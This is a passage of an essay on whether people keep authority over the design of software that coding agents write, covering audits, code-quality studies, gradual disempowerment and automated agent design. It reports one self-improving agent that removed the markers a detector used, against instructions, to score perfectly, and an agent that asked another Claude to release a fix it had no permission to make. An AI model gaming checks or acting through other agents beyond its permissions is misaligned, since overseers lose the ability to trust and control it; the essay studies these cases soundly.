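The audits let different contributors answer different questions, so they don't require any one person to understand the whole system, which has been impossible for large systems for decades. Nor does anyone have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. This is similar to the nuclear regulator's view of a design authority as the combined knowledge of several people. But that combined knowledge can still leave out how the parts work together. In the refund example, one engineer could explain the retry code well and another could do the same for how the scaffold reports a refused permission, but the fault lies in how the two interact. The auditors would find it only if they asked about that interaction.

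People might also cram. Short notice makes cramming harder, as do follow-up questions and a check of the answers against records from the time. Bodkin and colleagues hope that the lack of personal blame will reduce the temptation. Cramming does some good, since a team that studies its own code the night before ends up understanding it and may find something it wants to change. But it would make the company look better than it is, because the teams that weren't called in would have learned nothing.

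For a trial of 22 audits over three months, the researchers estimate about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time, or roughly seven staff hours per audit, not counting setup. The estimate covers meetings and paperwork, but not the cost of delayed releases or the time engineers would spend understanding their work well enough to pass. That time could be far greater. The audits are useful only if engineers do spend it, so if a company's engineers needed little time to prepare, either they already understood their work or the auditors were lenient.

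A company that stops a release because its staff can't explain it may fall behind a rival that doesn't check, so every company has a reason to weaken its audits. Bodkin and colleagues answer that independent auditors and public reports would make that harder, and that rules binding every company would be the best protection. They also point out that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Neither promise includes testing whether staff understand what they build. The auditors might also depend on the goodwill of the few companies they examine, which is a reason for someone other than those companies to choose them.

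The most serious weakness is that Bodkin and colleagues proposed the audits without having tried them in practice. They suggest a trial at a leading AI company that would impose no binding restrictions. One goal is for auditors who grade separately to agree on at least 90% of their ratings. That would show the grades are consistent, but two auditors can agree because both are easily impressed. The researchers acknowledge that a trial that found no gaps in understanding would be just as hard to interpret, since either the staff understand their work or the audit fails to detect the gaps.

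To address this, the trial could also question some engineers about contributions they had no part in, without telling the auditors which engineers these are. Those engineers should fail. If they passed after a day with the code and an AI assistant, the audit would be measuring how quickly people can pick up an explanation, and a pass would be weak evidence that an engineer had understood the design while it could still be changed.

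## Whether working software answers the worry

A company that needed only working software could skip comprehension audits. Firms run their accounts on programs whose design they never chose, and few feel they have lost anything. They need the program to do its job and someone who can change it when their needs change. If agents write software that meets both requirements, it seems to matter little who chose the design.

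Coding agents may strengthen this argument. Naur thought a program died when the people who understood it left, but a program that nobody understands can stay useful if each new model can read and change it. A bad default does little harm if an agent can replace it in an afternoon, and as models improve, they may pick better defaults than the owners would. Requiring people to understand every decision would then slow the work and sometimes make the software worse.

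The argument depends on a factual claim, that agent-written software works and stays maintainable, and on a judgement that its owners need nothing more.

### Parity at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says good code can mean code that works or code that another engineer can understand and build on. In the second sense, the company judges that Claude's code was worse than its engineers' in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026, and expects it to be better within the year. This judgment is based on staff opinion. The essay attributes it to "many" employees and acknowledges that they don't fully agree, but a highlighted version of the claim leaves that out. These employees know the code well, though they work for the company that sells Claude. A stronger test would have engineers rate code without knowing who wrote it.

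The company has measurements for the first sense. Claude Code succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude counted a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. Staff also correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year earlier.

Better models probably explain most of such a large rise. But both figures would also improve if engineers looked less closely, because an engineer who misses a mistake doesn't correct it. A session still counts as a success if Claude makes a choice that the engineer would have rejected had she noticed it.

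### Speed and complexity in open-source projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared changes in 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, between January 2024 and March 2025 with changes in 1,380 similar projects that hadn't adopted it. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by 30%, and a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 41%. Both stayed high, and modelling suggested that they later slowed the projects down.

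The researchers adjusted for the amount of code in each project, so growth alone is unlikely to explain the increase. But the study is dated. Its observations end in August 2025, and some projects adopted Cursor before it had a full agent mode. Developers could also choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the data don't show which they used.

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, compared 74 established Java projects that adopted coding agents with 77 similar projects that didn't, covering the six months before and after adoption. They counted architectural smells, which are patterns of dependency between parts of a program that tend to make it hard to change, such as two packages that each depend on the other. Relative to the comparison projects, adopters' code grew by 12.8% and their number of smells rose by 1.1%, an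 increase that could easily be due to chance. The adopters mostly used Claude Code, with some Cursor and Copilot, but the data don't show which models the tools ran.

That result doesn't rule out harm. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%, so smells may have grown almost as fast as the code. The projects were also more than six years old on average, so people had already settled the structure in which the agents worked. The measure also doesn't capture design intent, as Larsen and Moghaddam note, so a program can be free of smells and still have a structure its owners didn't want.

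The two studies needn't conflict. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest, but haven't tested, that agents may write more complex code inside each part of a program while respecting the boundaries between parts.

Having other people change the code later tests maintainability more directly. In their study of the company that doubled its output, He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment that did this and found no penalty for code that people had developed with AI. This result supports the objection, as do the company's flat revert rates. But people helped write the code in that experiment, so the result may not hold for code that an agent wrote alone.

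### Agents that extend their own code

In an established project, an agent can follow a structure that people designed. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when agents have to build on a structure they designed themselves. It has 36 problems, divided into 196 steps. In each problem, the agent writes a small program and then extends it as new requirements are added. In one, the agent writes a tool for searching Python code, then has to support other languages and new kinds of search. If it built the first version around Python alone, it has to rewrite code later. The requirements specify only the program's outward behaviour, so the agent chooses the structure. Each step starts without the earlier conversation, so the agent has only the existing code to go by.

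None of the 15 models tested, which included Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 and GPT-5.5, completed a whole problem without failing a test. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the steps. Tests from earlier steps carry over, so one early mistake can make every later step fail. GPT-5.5's score rises to 28.1% if only each step's new requirements count.

Orlanski and colleagues measure structure by counting the independent paths through each function, a number called its cyclomatic complexity (CC). Each function gets a weight of CC × √(lines of code), and "structural erosion" is the share of the total weight in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, which weighs 200, and ten functions with 4 paths and 16 lines, which weigh 16 each. Its erosion is 200/360, or 56%, and it rises if the agent keeps adding cases to the big function.

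Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and, over time, in 53% of the 473 open-source Python projects used as a human comparison. In one program, the main function that Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps because the model handled each new option by adding another pair of near-identical branches.

| | Erosion | Redundant or duplicated lines | Steps that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
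| Human comparison projects | 34% | 19% | Not tested |
| All 15 models, told only to solve the problem | 68% | 44% | 2.0–14.8% |
| GPT-5.5, told only to solve the problem | 49% | 32% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5, also told which bad habits to avoid | 21% | 21% | 9.2% |

The comparison with people is rough, because no people solved the same problems. A new feature also shifts these percentages more in a small new program than in a large old one. The last two rows are directly comparable. When the researchers listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's code had less than half as much erosion, but it passed fewer steps. Across the models tested this way, better instructions mostly lowered the initial level of erosion without slowing the decline in code quality.

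An owner can therefore get cleaner structure by asking for it, so she does have influence over the design. If she doesn't ask, the code follows the model's usual habits, and she can't see the difference in the test results.

### When owners specify the structure

Owners who want a particular design can specify it, but the program may then work less well. In *Constraint Decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) gave agents 80 tasks that all asked for the same web service, across eight frameworks. Some tasks left the structure open, while others added requirements cumulatively, starting with a layered architecture, then a particular database, then a particular library for accessing it. The share of checks passed by the more capable set-ups was on average 30 percentage points lower with all the requirements than with none. (Ghimire and Damian cite the drop as 27 points.) The size of the drop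 varied a lot, and the models tested, which included GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.5, are no longer the newest.

The agents mostly followed the structural rules. The researchers scored a run zero if it broke a rule, but without that penalty the average drop would still be 28 points. The programs had roughly the structure the owner asked for but behaved incorrectly. Requiring the PostgreSQL database had the largest effect, about 19 points, compared with about 9 for the layered architecture.

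Newer models still have trouble with this kind of software. *BackendForge* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and reports that they get many individual behaviours right but rarely build a fully correct service.

So an owner who picks the database may get a worse program than one who lets the agent follow its habits. She may have a good reason for her choice, such as staff who know how to run that database. But if she judges only by test results, she will see a case for letting the agent choose.

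Agents seem to break stated rules only rarely in existing projects. Ghimire and Damian wrote automatic checks for 184 rules about which parts of a project may depend on which others. Existing code already broke 33 of these rules on the day they were written down, and nearly all of those 33 stayed broken. In an exploratory comparison of 7,480 later commits, agent-assisted commits broke a rule 0.29% of the time and other commits did so 0.16% of the time. There were only 14 breaches in total, so the difference could be chance.

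Models enforce rules much less reliably when nobody states them. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) describes a test with six ordinary rules about what a database may contain, such as a ban on two records sharing an identifier. When the request left the rules out, the model's database commands enforced none of them in any of 60 trials. When the request listed them all, four of 60 answers still had no check, and others enforced the rules incorrectly. The paper recommends building such rules into the database, which can then enforce them no matter who writes the commands.

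### What the tests leave out

Even if agents' code became as good as anyone's, the quality of a system would still be different from people's authority over its design. Quality is how well the system does what people need, including how easily they can change it. People have authority when the system is the way it is because they chose it. They can choose a bad design, and an agent can give them a good one that they never considered.

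The difference matters most for properties of an agent system that ordinary tests seldom cover. A hypothetical firm has an agent that reads suppliers' emails, enters their invoices into the accounts and pays them. A coding agent built this invoice agent, which passes every test.

| Property | What the coding agent built | Why no test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of permissions | One key that can read and change the whole accounting system | The agent never lacks the access it needs |
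| What the log keeps | Every entry in the accounts, but not the email that led to it | The tests compare entries with invoices |
| When it asks a person | Before a payment over $5,000, but not before changing a supplier's bank details | The test emails include large payments but no new bank details |
| How easily it stops | Only at the end of a batch of up to 200 invoices | The tests let every batch finish |

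Tests can also push these choices toward giving agents more access and having them ask people fewer questions. An agent with too little access fails a task, but one with too much completes it, so a coding agent that works until the tests pass has a reason to add permissions and none to remove them. An automatic test may also stall if the agent being tested stops to ask a person a question.

Better tests could cover all four properties. For instance, an engineer could check that the agent can't delete a supplier or that it stops within a second. But she would first have to decide that the agent should behave that way.

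Developers don't often write such decisions down for coding agents. Ghimire and Damian cite a study in which context files rarely included security instructions. In another study they cite, practitioners rated architectural constraints highly important, but their projects' rules mostly covered workflow and formatting.

Some of the choices in the table are mistakes. Most engineers would object to changing bank details without asking anyone, and a better coding agent or a security review might catch it. The log is harder to judge, because keeping suppliers' emails helps the firm trace an error but also means an intruder could read them. Two sensible firms could decide this differently, so a better coding agent can't settle it without knowing what the firm cares about. The same is true of stopping the agent. A firm worried about half-entered batches may prefer to let each one finish, while one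 worried about fraud may want the agent to stop at once.

A good record is weak evidence about such choices, because they may make no difference for years. If a firm needs an emergency stop in one year out of twenty, it has a 95% chance of getting through a given year without learning whether the stop is fast enough.

### Whether authority matters beyond results

One view is that design authority is only a means to good systems. If the firm's owner would have approved every choice once somebody explained it, she has saved time and lost nothing by not making those choices herself. On this view, she no more needs to make them than a patient needs to choose the surgeon's stitches.

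Even on this view, she has a reason to keep authority while she doesn't know how well the agent's choices suit her. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, test results are evidence of congruence only for what the tests measure. She could get evidence about the rest by examining a random sample of the agent's choices. As with the comprehension audits, if she examined 300 and objected to none, she could be about 95% confident that she would object to fewer than 1% of the others. She might then reasonably stop checking choices of that kind until the model changes. But this calculation treats all choices as equally important, and the few she would object to could include the rule about bank details. She would also need a list of choices to sample from, which coding agents don't usually provide.

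The other view is that people who answer for a system must have been able to choose what it is like. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, people may blame the nearest human operator even though that person had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a "moral crumple zone" protects the technological system at the operator's expense.

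Elish was writing about people who operate automated systems, but a reviewer of agent-written code can end up in the same position. Suppose a fraudster emails the firm new bank details for a supplier. The agent enters them, and the next payment goes to the fraudster. The records show that an engineer approved the code, but she had only ten minutes to review it, with an accurate description and passing tests. If people can answer for a system only when they were able to choose it, something was wrong even while the system was producing good results, because she already risked being blamed for a rule she had no real chance to consider.

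However, people often answer for things they didn't choose, as in some forms of legal liability. A firm can pay compensation for harm it didn't choose to cause, and it can buy insurance to cover the payment. Elish's concern has more force when the consequence is personal, such as dismissal or disgrace.

The firm could also fix the mismatch by taking the blame itself instead of putting it on the engineer, on the grounds that it chose to use a coding agent and decided how much time reviewers get. That would be fairer to her, but still nobody would have decided that the agent may change bank details without asking. The firm would pay the supplier but could not give it a reason why the agent was able to do that.

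The two views differ on whether the engineer needs to consider a choice she would have approved anyway. If authority is only a means to good results, making her consider it wastes her time. But if people should answer only for what they could have chosen, she needs a real chance to consider the choice before the firm puts her name on it.

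## Whether authority can pass to AI without a decision to delegate

Suppose the firm whose agent pays suppliers looks for the person who decided that the agent could change bank details without asking. An engineer approved the code, her manager set the time she had for review, and an executive bought the coding agent, but none of them decided to give the payment agent that permission. If the firm's software contains hundreds of design choices that no one at the firm made, the firm has lost much of its authority over the design without anyone proposing to give it up.

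### The argument

The claim that authority can slip away like this rests on five premises:

1. Each step in handing work to coding agents is reasonable by itself.
2. Each step leaves people with less time for design decisions, or less knowledge of them.
3. People go on formally approving changes, so nothing prompts them to decide who should settle the design.
4. Rivals and productivity targets penalise whoever slows down.
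5. Taking decisions back gets more expensive the longer people wait.

Authority over a design can pass to AI without anyone choosing that. The authority that passes is what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, or effective control over decisions, since a coding agent doesn't gain the recognised right to decide. People can therefore lose design authority without anyone else fully acquiring it.

The first two premises explain how people lose authority, the third why they may not notice, and the last two why they might not recover it after noticing. A team that had no rivals and could easily rewrite its system could still lose authority, but it could start taking it back as soon as it noticed.

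### Steps that each make sense

A team might let an agent first complete lines, then write functions, write tests, review changes, and finally approve the changes that look safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step saves many hours but reduces the share of design decisions the team understands by 7% relative to the step before. After ten such steps, that share is 48% of what it was at the start (0.93¹⁰). The team would have rejected a proposal to give up half of its understanding at once, but each decision it made involved a loss of only 7%.

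The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises her account. Engineers had documented erosion in the seals of the booster rockets for years, but each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a practice that breaks a safety norm comes to seem normal because it repeatedly causes no disaster. The people who authorised the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. By then the burden of proof had reversed, so engineers who wanted to wait had to show that launching was dangerous.

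Barkett and colleagues find the same pattern in Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor data. The software began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing then gave it more power over the aircraft and made it rely on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable.

A software team can draw the same bad inference when months of silent approvals pass without an incident. But NASA's engineers had a norm and could see when physical damage violated it. When a coding agent picks a retry rule, there is often no norm that a person should have picked it, and there is no visible damage. Software teams therefore get fewer warnings than NASA did. Vaughan's case also ended in disaster, while organisations that were right to relax a rule seldom face a public inquiry. Barkett and colleagues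 say their cases show how such drift works, but not how often it leads to failure.

A critic could reply that a step which predictably reduces control isn't reasonable if the team ignores that loss. On this view, the team was careless, and calling this "drift" understates its fault. The objection is fair, and the premise is safer if limited to the claim that each step looks reasonable to the people taking it. The carelessness in any one step may be very small, and the argument still holds if it is.

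It can also be hard to know when to defer to a model. Anthropic examined 129 moments in which a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude judged that the best model in April 2026 made a better suggestion than the researcher 64% of the time. In another 127 moments, chosen because the researcher's next move had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Always deferring would usually help a researcher when she was about to make a mistake and hurt her when she wasn't, and she wouldn't know in advance which situation she was in.

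### Less time and less knowledge

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, based her warning about unpractised skills on chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the system and take over when something goes wrong, which is when the work needs the most skill. But people learn a process by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that plants were relying on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that the next generation wouldn't have their skills.

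She also doubted that operators could monitor automation well. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can hardly check those decisions one by one, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

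An approval without a comment may resemble one of those log entries. However, a plant operator may have seconds or minutes to rescue a process that has already gone wrong, while a code reviewer usually has more time. She can run the code, ask a colleague about it and leave the change unmerged overnight. Bainbridge thought the operator's task was impossible, but the reviewer's can be difficult without being impossible. Bainbridge was also concerned with the skill of running a plant that somebody else had designed. A reviewer needs to know what other designs the agent could have chosen, and no alarm sounds when it picks one she wouldn't want.

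The best objection to this premise is that agents save time, which people can spend on design. Reviewers may also compensate by being stricter. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report in *Plausible Is Not Enough* that 61.1% of the 239 practitioners they surveyed demand more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, while 19.4% would block a human-written one.

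Those are self-reports. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Labelling the revision as AI-written or human-written had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Reviewers can also judge the changes they study more strictly while studying a smaller share of them. The premise therefore holds for teams that spend the saved time on more code rather than on design. How a team spends that time depends largely on what its employer rewards.

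### Approvals that continue as before

When Boeing sought certification for the 737 MAX, its own employees did much of the safety analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) nominally oversaw, according to Barkett and colleagues. The FAA still certified the aircraft, so anyone who looked only at the approval would have seen nothing unusual.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that whole societies could lose control in a similar way. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people influence them directly, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought to function. The second reason is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI does most of the work, people have only their direct influence left, and that weakens too. Elections might continue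 while politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, draft those laws and explain existing ones. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose influence this way, even if no AI seeks power.

The same distinction applies to software. Until recently, somebody usually thought about the design decisions in new code, because a person had to write it. No rule required this, and formal approval was an extra check. When agents write the code, teams have to rely on approval alone, although they designed it as a supplement.

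The comparison is weaker on who could reverse the process, because a software firm has managers who can quickly change its procedures, while nobody is in charge of an economy or a culture. Another difference is that Kulveit and colleagues worry about systems that stop serving people, whereas a team can lose authority over software that serves it well. They offer a theory of what might happen, with historical parallels but no measurements of this process.

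Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' theory leaves out resistance. He argues that feedback in their scenario only makes the problem worse, whereas in reality people notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland's book on military technology, in which a new technology opens a door and people still decide whether to go through it.

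The idea that nothing prompts a decision faces a serious objection, because accountants find double refunds, employees complain and security researchers publish embarrassing reports. But people can resist only what they notice, so they would probably resist a flood of bad pull requests, which annoys reviewers every day, much more strongly than a working retry rule that nobody chose.

### What slowing down costs

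Some employers pressure staff to use AI. He and colleagues mention that Shopify made effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of all staff and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. The company they studied based its target on the number of merged pull requests. By that measure, an engineer who spent an afternoon deciding what a log should keep would have looked less productive than one who accepted the agent's choice.

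Competition between companies can have the same effect. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that give AI more control. Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck in its own work. It also argues that one AI developer pausing alone would mainly change who was in front. Pausing AI development is a much bigger step than slowing code review, but a company that reviews every line while its rivals don't has a similar problem.

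Markets also punish bad software, so competition might push firms to keep control where it matters. Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, gives an example that suggests firms can have both speed and reliability. Clinton is Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. He says Intercom, another software company, automatically approves 19% of its pull requests, and that it doubled its deployments while downtime from breaking changes fell by 35%. (His article appears on the website for Claude, which Anthropic sells for this kind of work.)

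Competition protects the quality of AI agent systems better than it protects human authority over their design. Customers notice downtime, so a firm that reduces it may gain sales. Few customers will ever learn whether a person chose how an agent stops or what its log keeps. A firm that maintains authority over those choices pays for it every day and may get nothing back until something goes wrong.

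The premise is weaker within a single company. The chief technology officer at He and colleagues' company set the target in an email and could have changed it in another. When managers blame competition for rushed reviews, the cause may be a target they set themselves.

### Whether reversal gets more expensive

Coding agents make this the most doubtful premise, because they reduce the work of changing code. Suppose a team used to need 100 hours to rewrite its permission rule and 20 hours to find out what depended on the old one. If agents cut the rewriting to 10 hours, reversing the decision takes less time than before unless finding out what depends on the rule now takes more than 110 hours. That search probably won't take so long for one rule in a small system.

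A design is likely to become harder to understand over time, as more programs come to depend on it and fewer people remember why it is that way. Kulveit and colleagues describe a related effect in the wider economy, where people stop training for a task they expect AI to take over, which makes it harder to do without the AI. A firm can buy more computing power to rewrite code, but it can't quickly hire an engineer with five years' experience of its own payment system.

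A team can often still reverse a single decision, but recovering the ability to make thousands of them may take years. This premise is needed to show that people will have trouble regaining authority, but not to show that authority can pass to AI without anyone choosing to delegate it.

### Decisions about speed and decisions about authority

Many of these steps were explicit decisions. Lopopolo says his team at OpenAI banned handwritten code to force itself to build whatever it needed to work much faster. The team also kept few checks that could block a merge, because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". At the company with the productivity target, somebody must have set up the automatic approvals that began late in the study.

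People did make a choice, but it is less clear what they chose. The email that He and colleagues describe set a goal, a deadline and a metric, so it was a decision about speed. Output hardly changed when the officer sent the email. It didn't approach double until ten months later, as developers used the tools more, and human review became rarer over that time. Lopopolo's team came closer to deciding about authority. It openly left Codex free within fixed boundaries, so it knew it was giving up some choices, even though it couldn't list them all. But Lopopolo also says the team moved almost all review to agents "over time", which sounds more like a gradual change than a decision.

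A researcher with access to a company's records could look for the difference.

| Document | A decision only about speed | A decision about authority as well |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Gives a target and a deadline | Says which kinds of design decision agents may make |
| Rule for automatic approval | Picks changes by size or test results | Picks changes by what they could affect, and lists what a person must still decide |
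| Minutes of the discussion | Compare hours saved with bugs missed | Show someone asking who will choose permissions and logs, and getting an answer |
| Later progress reports | Count output and incidents | List agents' choices that people would have made differently, and say who can withdraw the permission |

One could check whether any such set of documents allows an agent to decide to repeat a refund. If it does, the company has delegated that choice, perhaps unwisely. If the documents don't cover the choice even in general terms, the agent that makes it has probably received authority that nobody meant to give it. The documents can be misleading, because people also reach understandings they never write down and sometimes record reasons they didn't have.

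The explicit decisions therefore show that authority does not pass to AI without anyone deciding anything. It may still pass as a side effect of decisions about something else.

### Handing over the design on purpose

Some researchers have delegated scaffold design deliberately. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), Hu, Lu and Clune had a language model invent new agents by writing their code. The model is given an archive of earlier agents with their scores and writes a new agent. The system tests the new agent on a set of problems, adds it to the archive with its score, and repeats. The archive starts with designs that people had published.

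In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent rewrite its own scaffold. The system picks a version of the agent from its archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. A model examines that version's failures and proposes an improvement, which the agent then makes to its own code. The new version takes a programming test and joins the archive if it still works as a coding agent. The share of SWE-bench problems solved rose from 20% to 50% with the same underlying model. A successor, *Hyperagents* (2026), also lets the AI rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements.

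| System | What the AI could change | What people kept |
|---|---|---|
| *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* | The code of the agents it invented | The objective, the test problems, the starting designs and the search procedure |
| *Darwin Gödel Machine* | The agent's own code, including its editing tools | The objective, the test problems, the underlying model and the rule for picking which version to improve |
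| *Hyperagents* | The agent's code and the procedure for improving it | The tasks and how to score them |

The researchers may not know why a winning scaffold looks the way it does, but they decided to leave its design to the search, said so publicly, and can end the search or discard its result. They also chose the search space, which is very large in the first two systems because it includes almost any design that can be written in ordinary code.

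Even then they can lose more authority than they meant to. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers wanted to stop the agent from claiming to have used tools when it hadn't. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' detector relied on, although they had told it to leave the markers alone. They discovered this by inspecting the record of changes. If a search rewards only solved problems, it also keeps whatever logging the winning agent happens to have, without evaluating it.

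### Open-source projects that wrote rules

Many open-source projects have made rules about AI contributions. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) found such policies in 245 of the 2,000 most popular eligible projects on GitHub. They added the policies of 36 other well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel, for a total of 281.

Of these policies, 83.3% allow or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. Most of the policies (67.3%) require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, understanding or testing the code, while 48.8% require disclosure and 43.4% make the human contributor accountable. Some projects refuse agents that work without supervision. Bitcoin's policy, for example, says autonomous agents should not open or drive pull requests.

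The projects acted quickly. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 dedicated AI policy files over time. Of these, 84 date from 2026, and maintainers had already revised about half. Some rules also protect the skills that Bainbridge feared people would lose. One change forbids using AI on tasks that are labelled as easy and come with instructions, presumably so that newcomers can learn from them.

These rules show that people can resist, but suggest that they mostly resist what they notice. Hora and colleagues found 31 revisions with a clear explanation. The most common reasons were low-quality contributions and unclear disclosure, and no explanation mentioned agents making design decisions. A contributor can disclose her use of AI, test the code and accept responsibility for it without knowing what choices the agent made. When deciding what counts as substantial code, the Godot game engine project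 presumes that a change of fewer than 15 lines is trivial "unless otherwise shown", but the flawed permission check described earlier took only five lines.

The project SHAP comes closer to recording decisions. Its instruction file for Claude distinguishes between code Claude wrote independently, code it wrote under a user's direction, and advice it gave that the user then carried out. Such a record could show that an idea came from Claude even though a person typed it, but SHAP relies on Claude to classify its own work.

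It isn't clear how much such policies change behavior. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Chen and others in which projects that adopted explicit AI policies had more disclosure and richer discussion during review, but projects that write policies may already care more about review. Open-source maintainers also have an advantage over many company engineers, because they can usually close a stranger's pull request without missing a productivity target.

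### Which code people must review at Anthropic

Anthropic is under far more pressure to move quickly, but it has still decided where it wants human review. Clinton says the company sorts its code by risk and reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code". Some codebases require strict human approval throughout. When Claude approves a change, the company logs the reasons, and people review a sample weighted towards riskier changes. He and colleagues similarly recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review and keeping track of code that people no longer read.

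The company also tests its AI reviewers before trusting them. A new reviewer posts comments for people to approve, and staff try to get malicious changes past it. This is a better basis for trust than months without an incident, which people mistakenly relied on in Vaughan's account.

But Clinton's criterion is security. He lists compromised agents, poisoned software packages and ordinary vulnerabilities as the threats, so a change to how long log entries are kept could count as low risk even if people would disagree about it. He also says teams may now approve their own projects if Claude rates the launch as low enough risk. The company chose that rule openly, once it had confidence in Claude's ratings. Claude's rating therefore helps determine which projects get a security review by another person.

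Clinton describes one transfer of control that the company did catch. After a model upgrade, an agent that investigates incidents contacted another Claude over Slack and asked it to release a fix. The first agent had no permission to change the company's live systems, but the second could write code, and nobody had decided that the first could act through the second. A human review stopped the fix. Clinton concluded that the company should set boundaries by what an agent can access, including other agents, instead of relying on its instructions or beliefs about what the model can do.

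Here an ordinary approval step did prompt people to decide who should have control. The request was unusual enough for a reviewer to notice, whereas a change that made the log keep only the final result of each retry would have looked like any other pull request.
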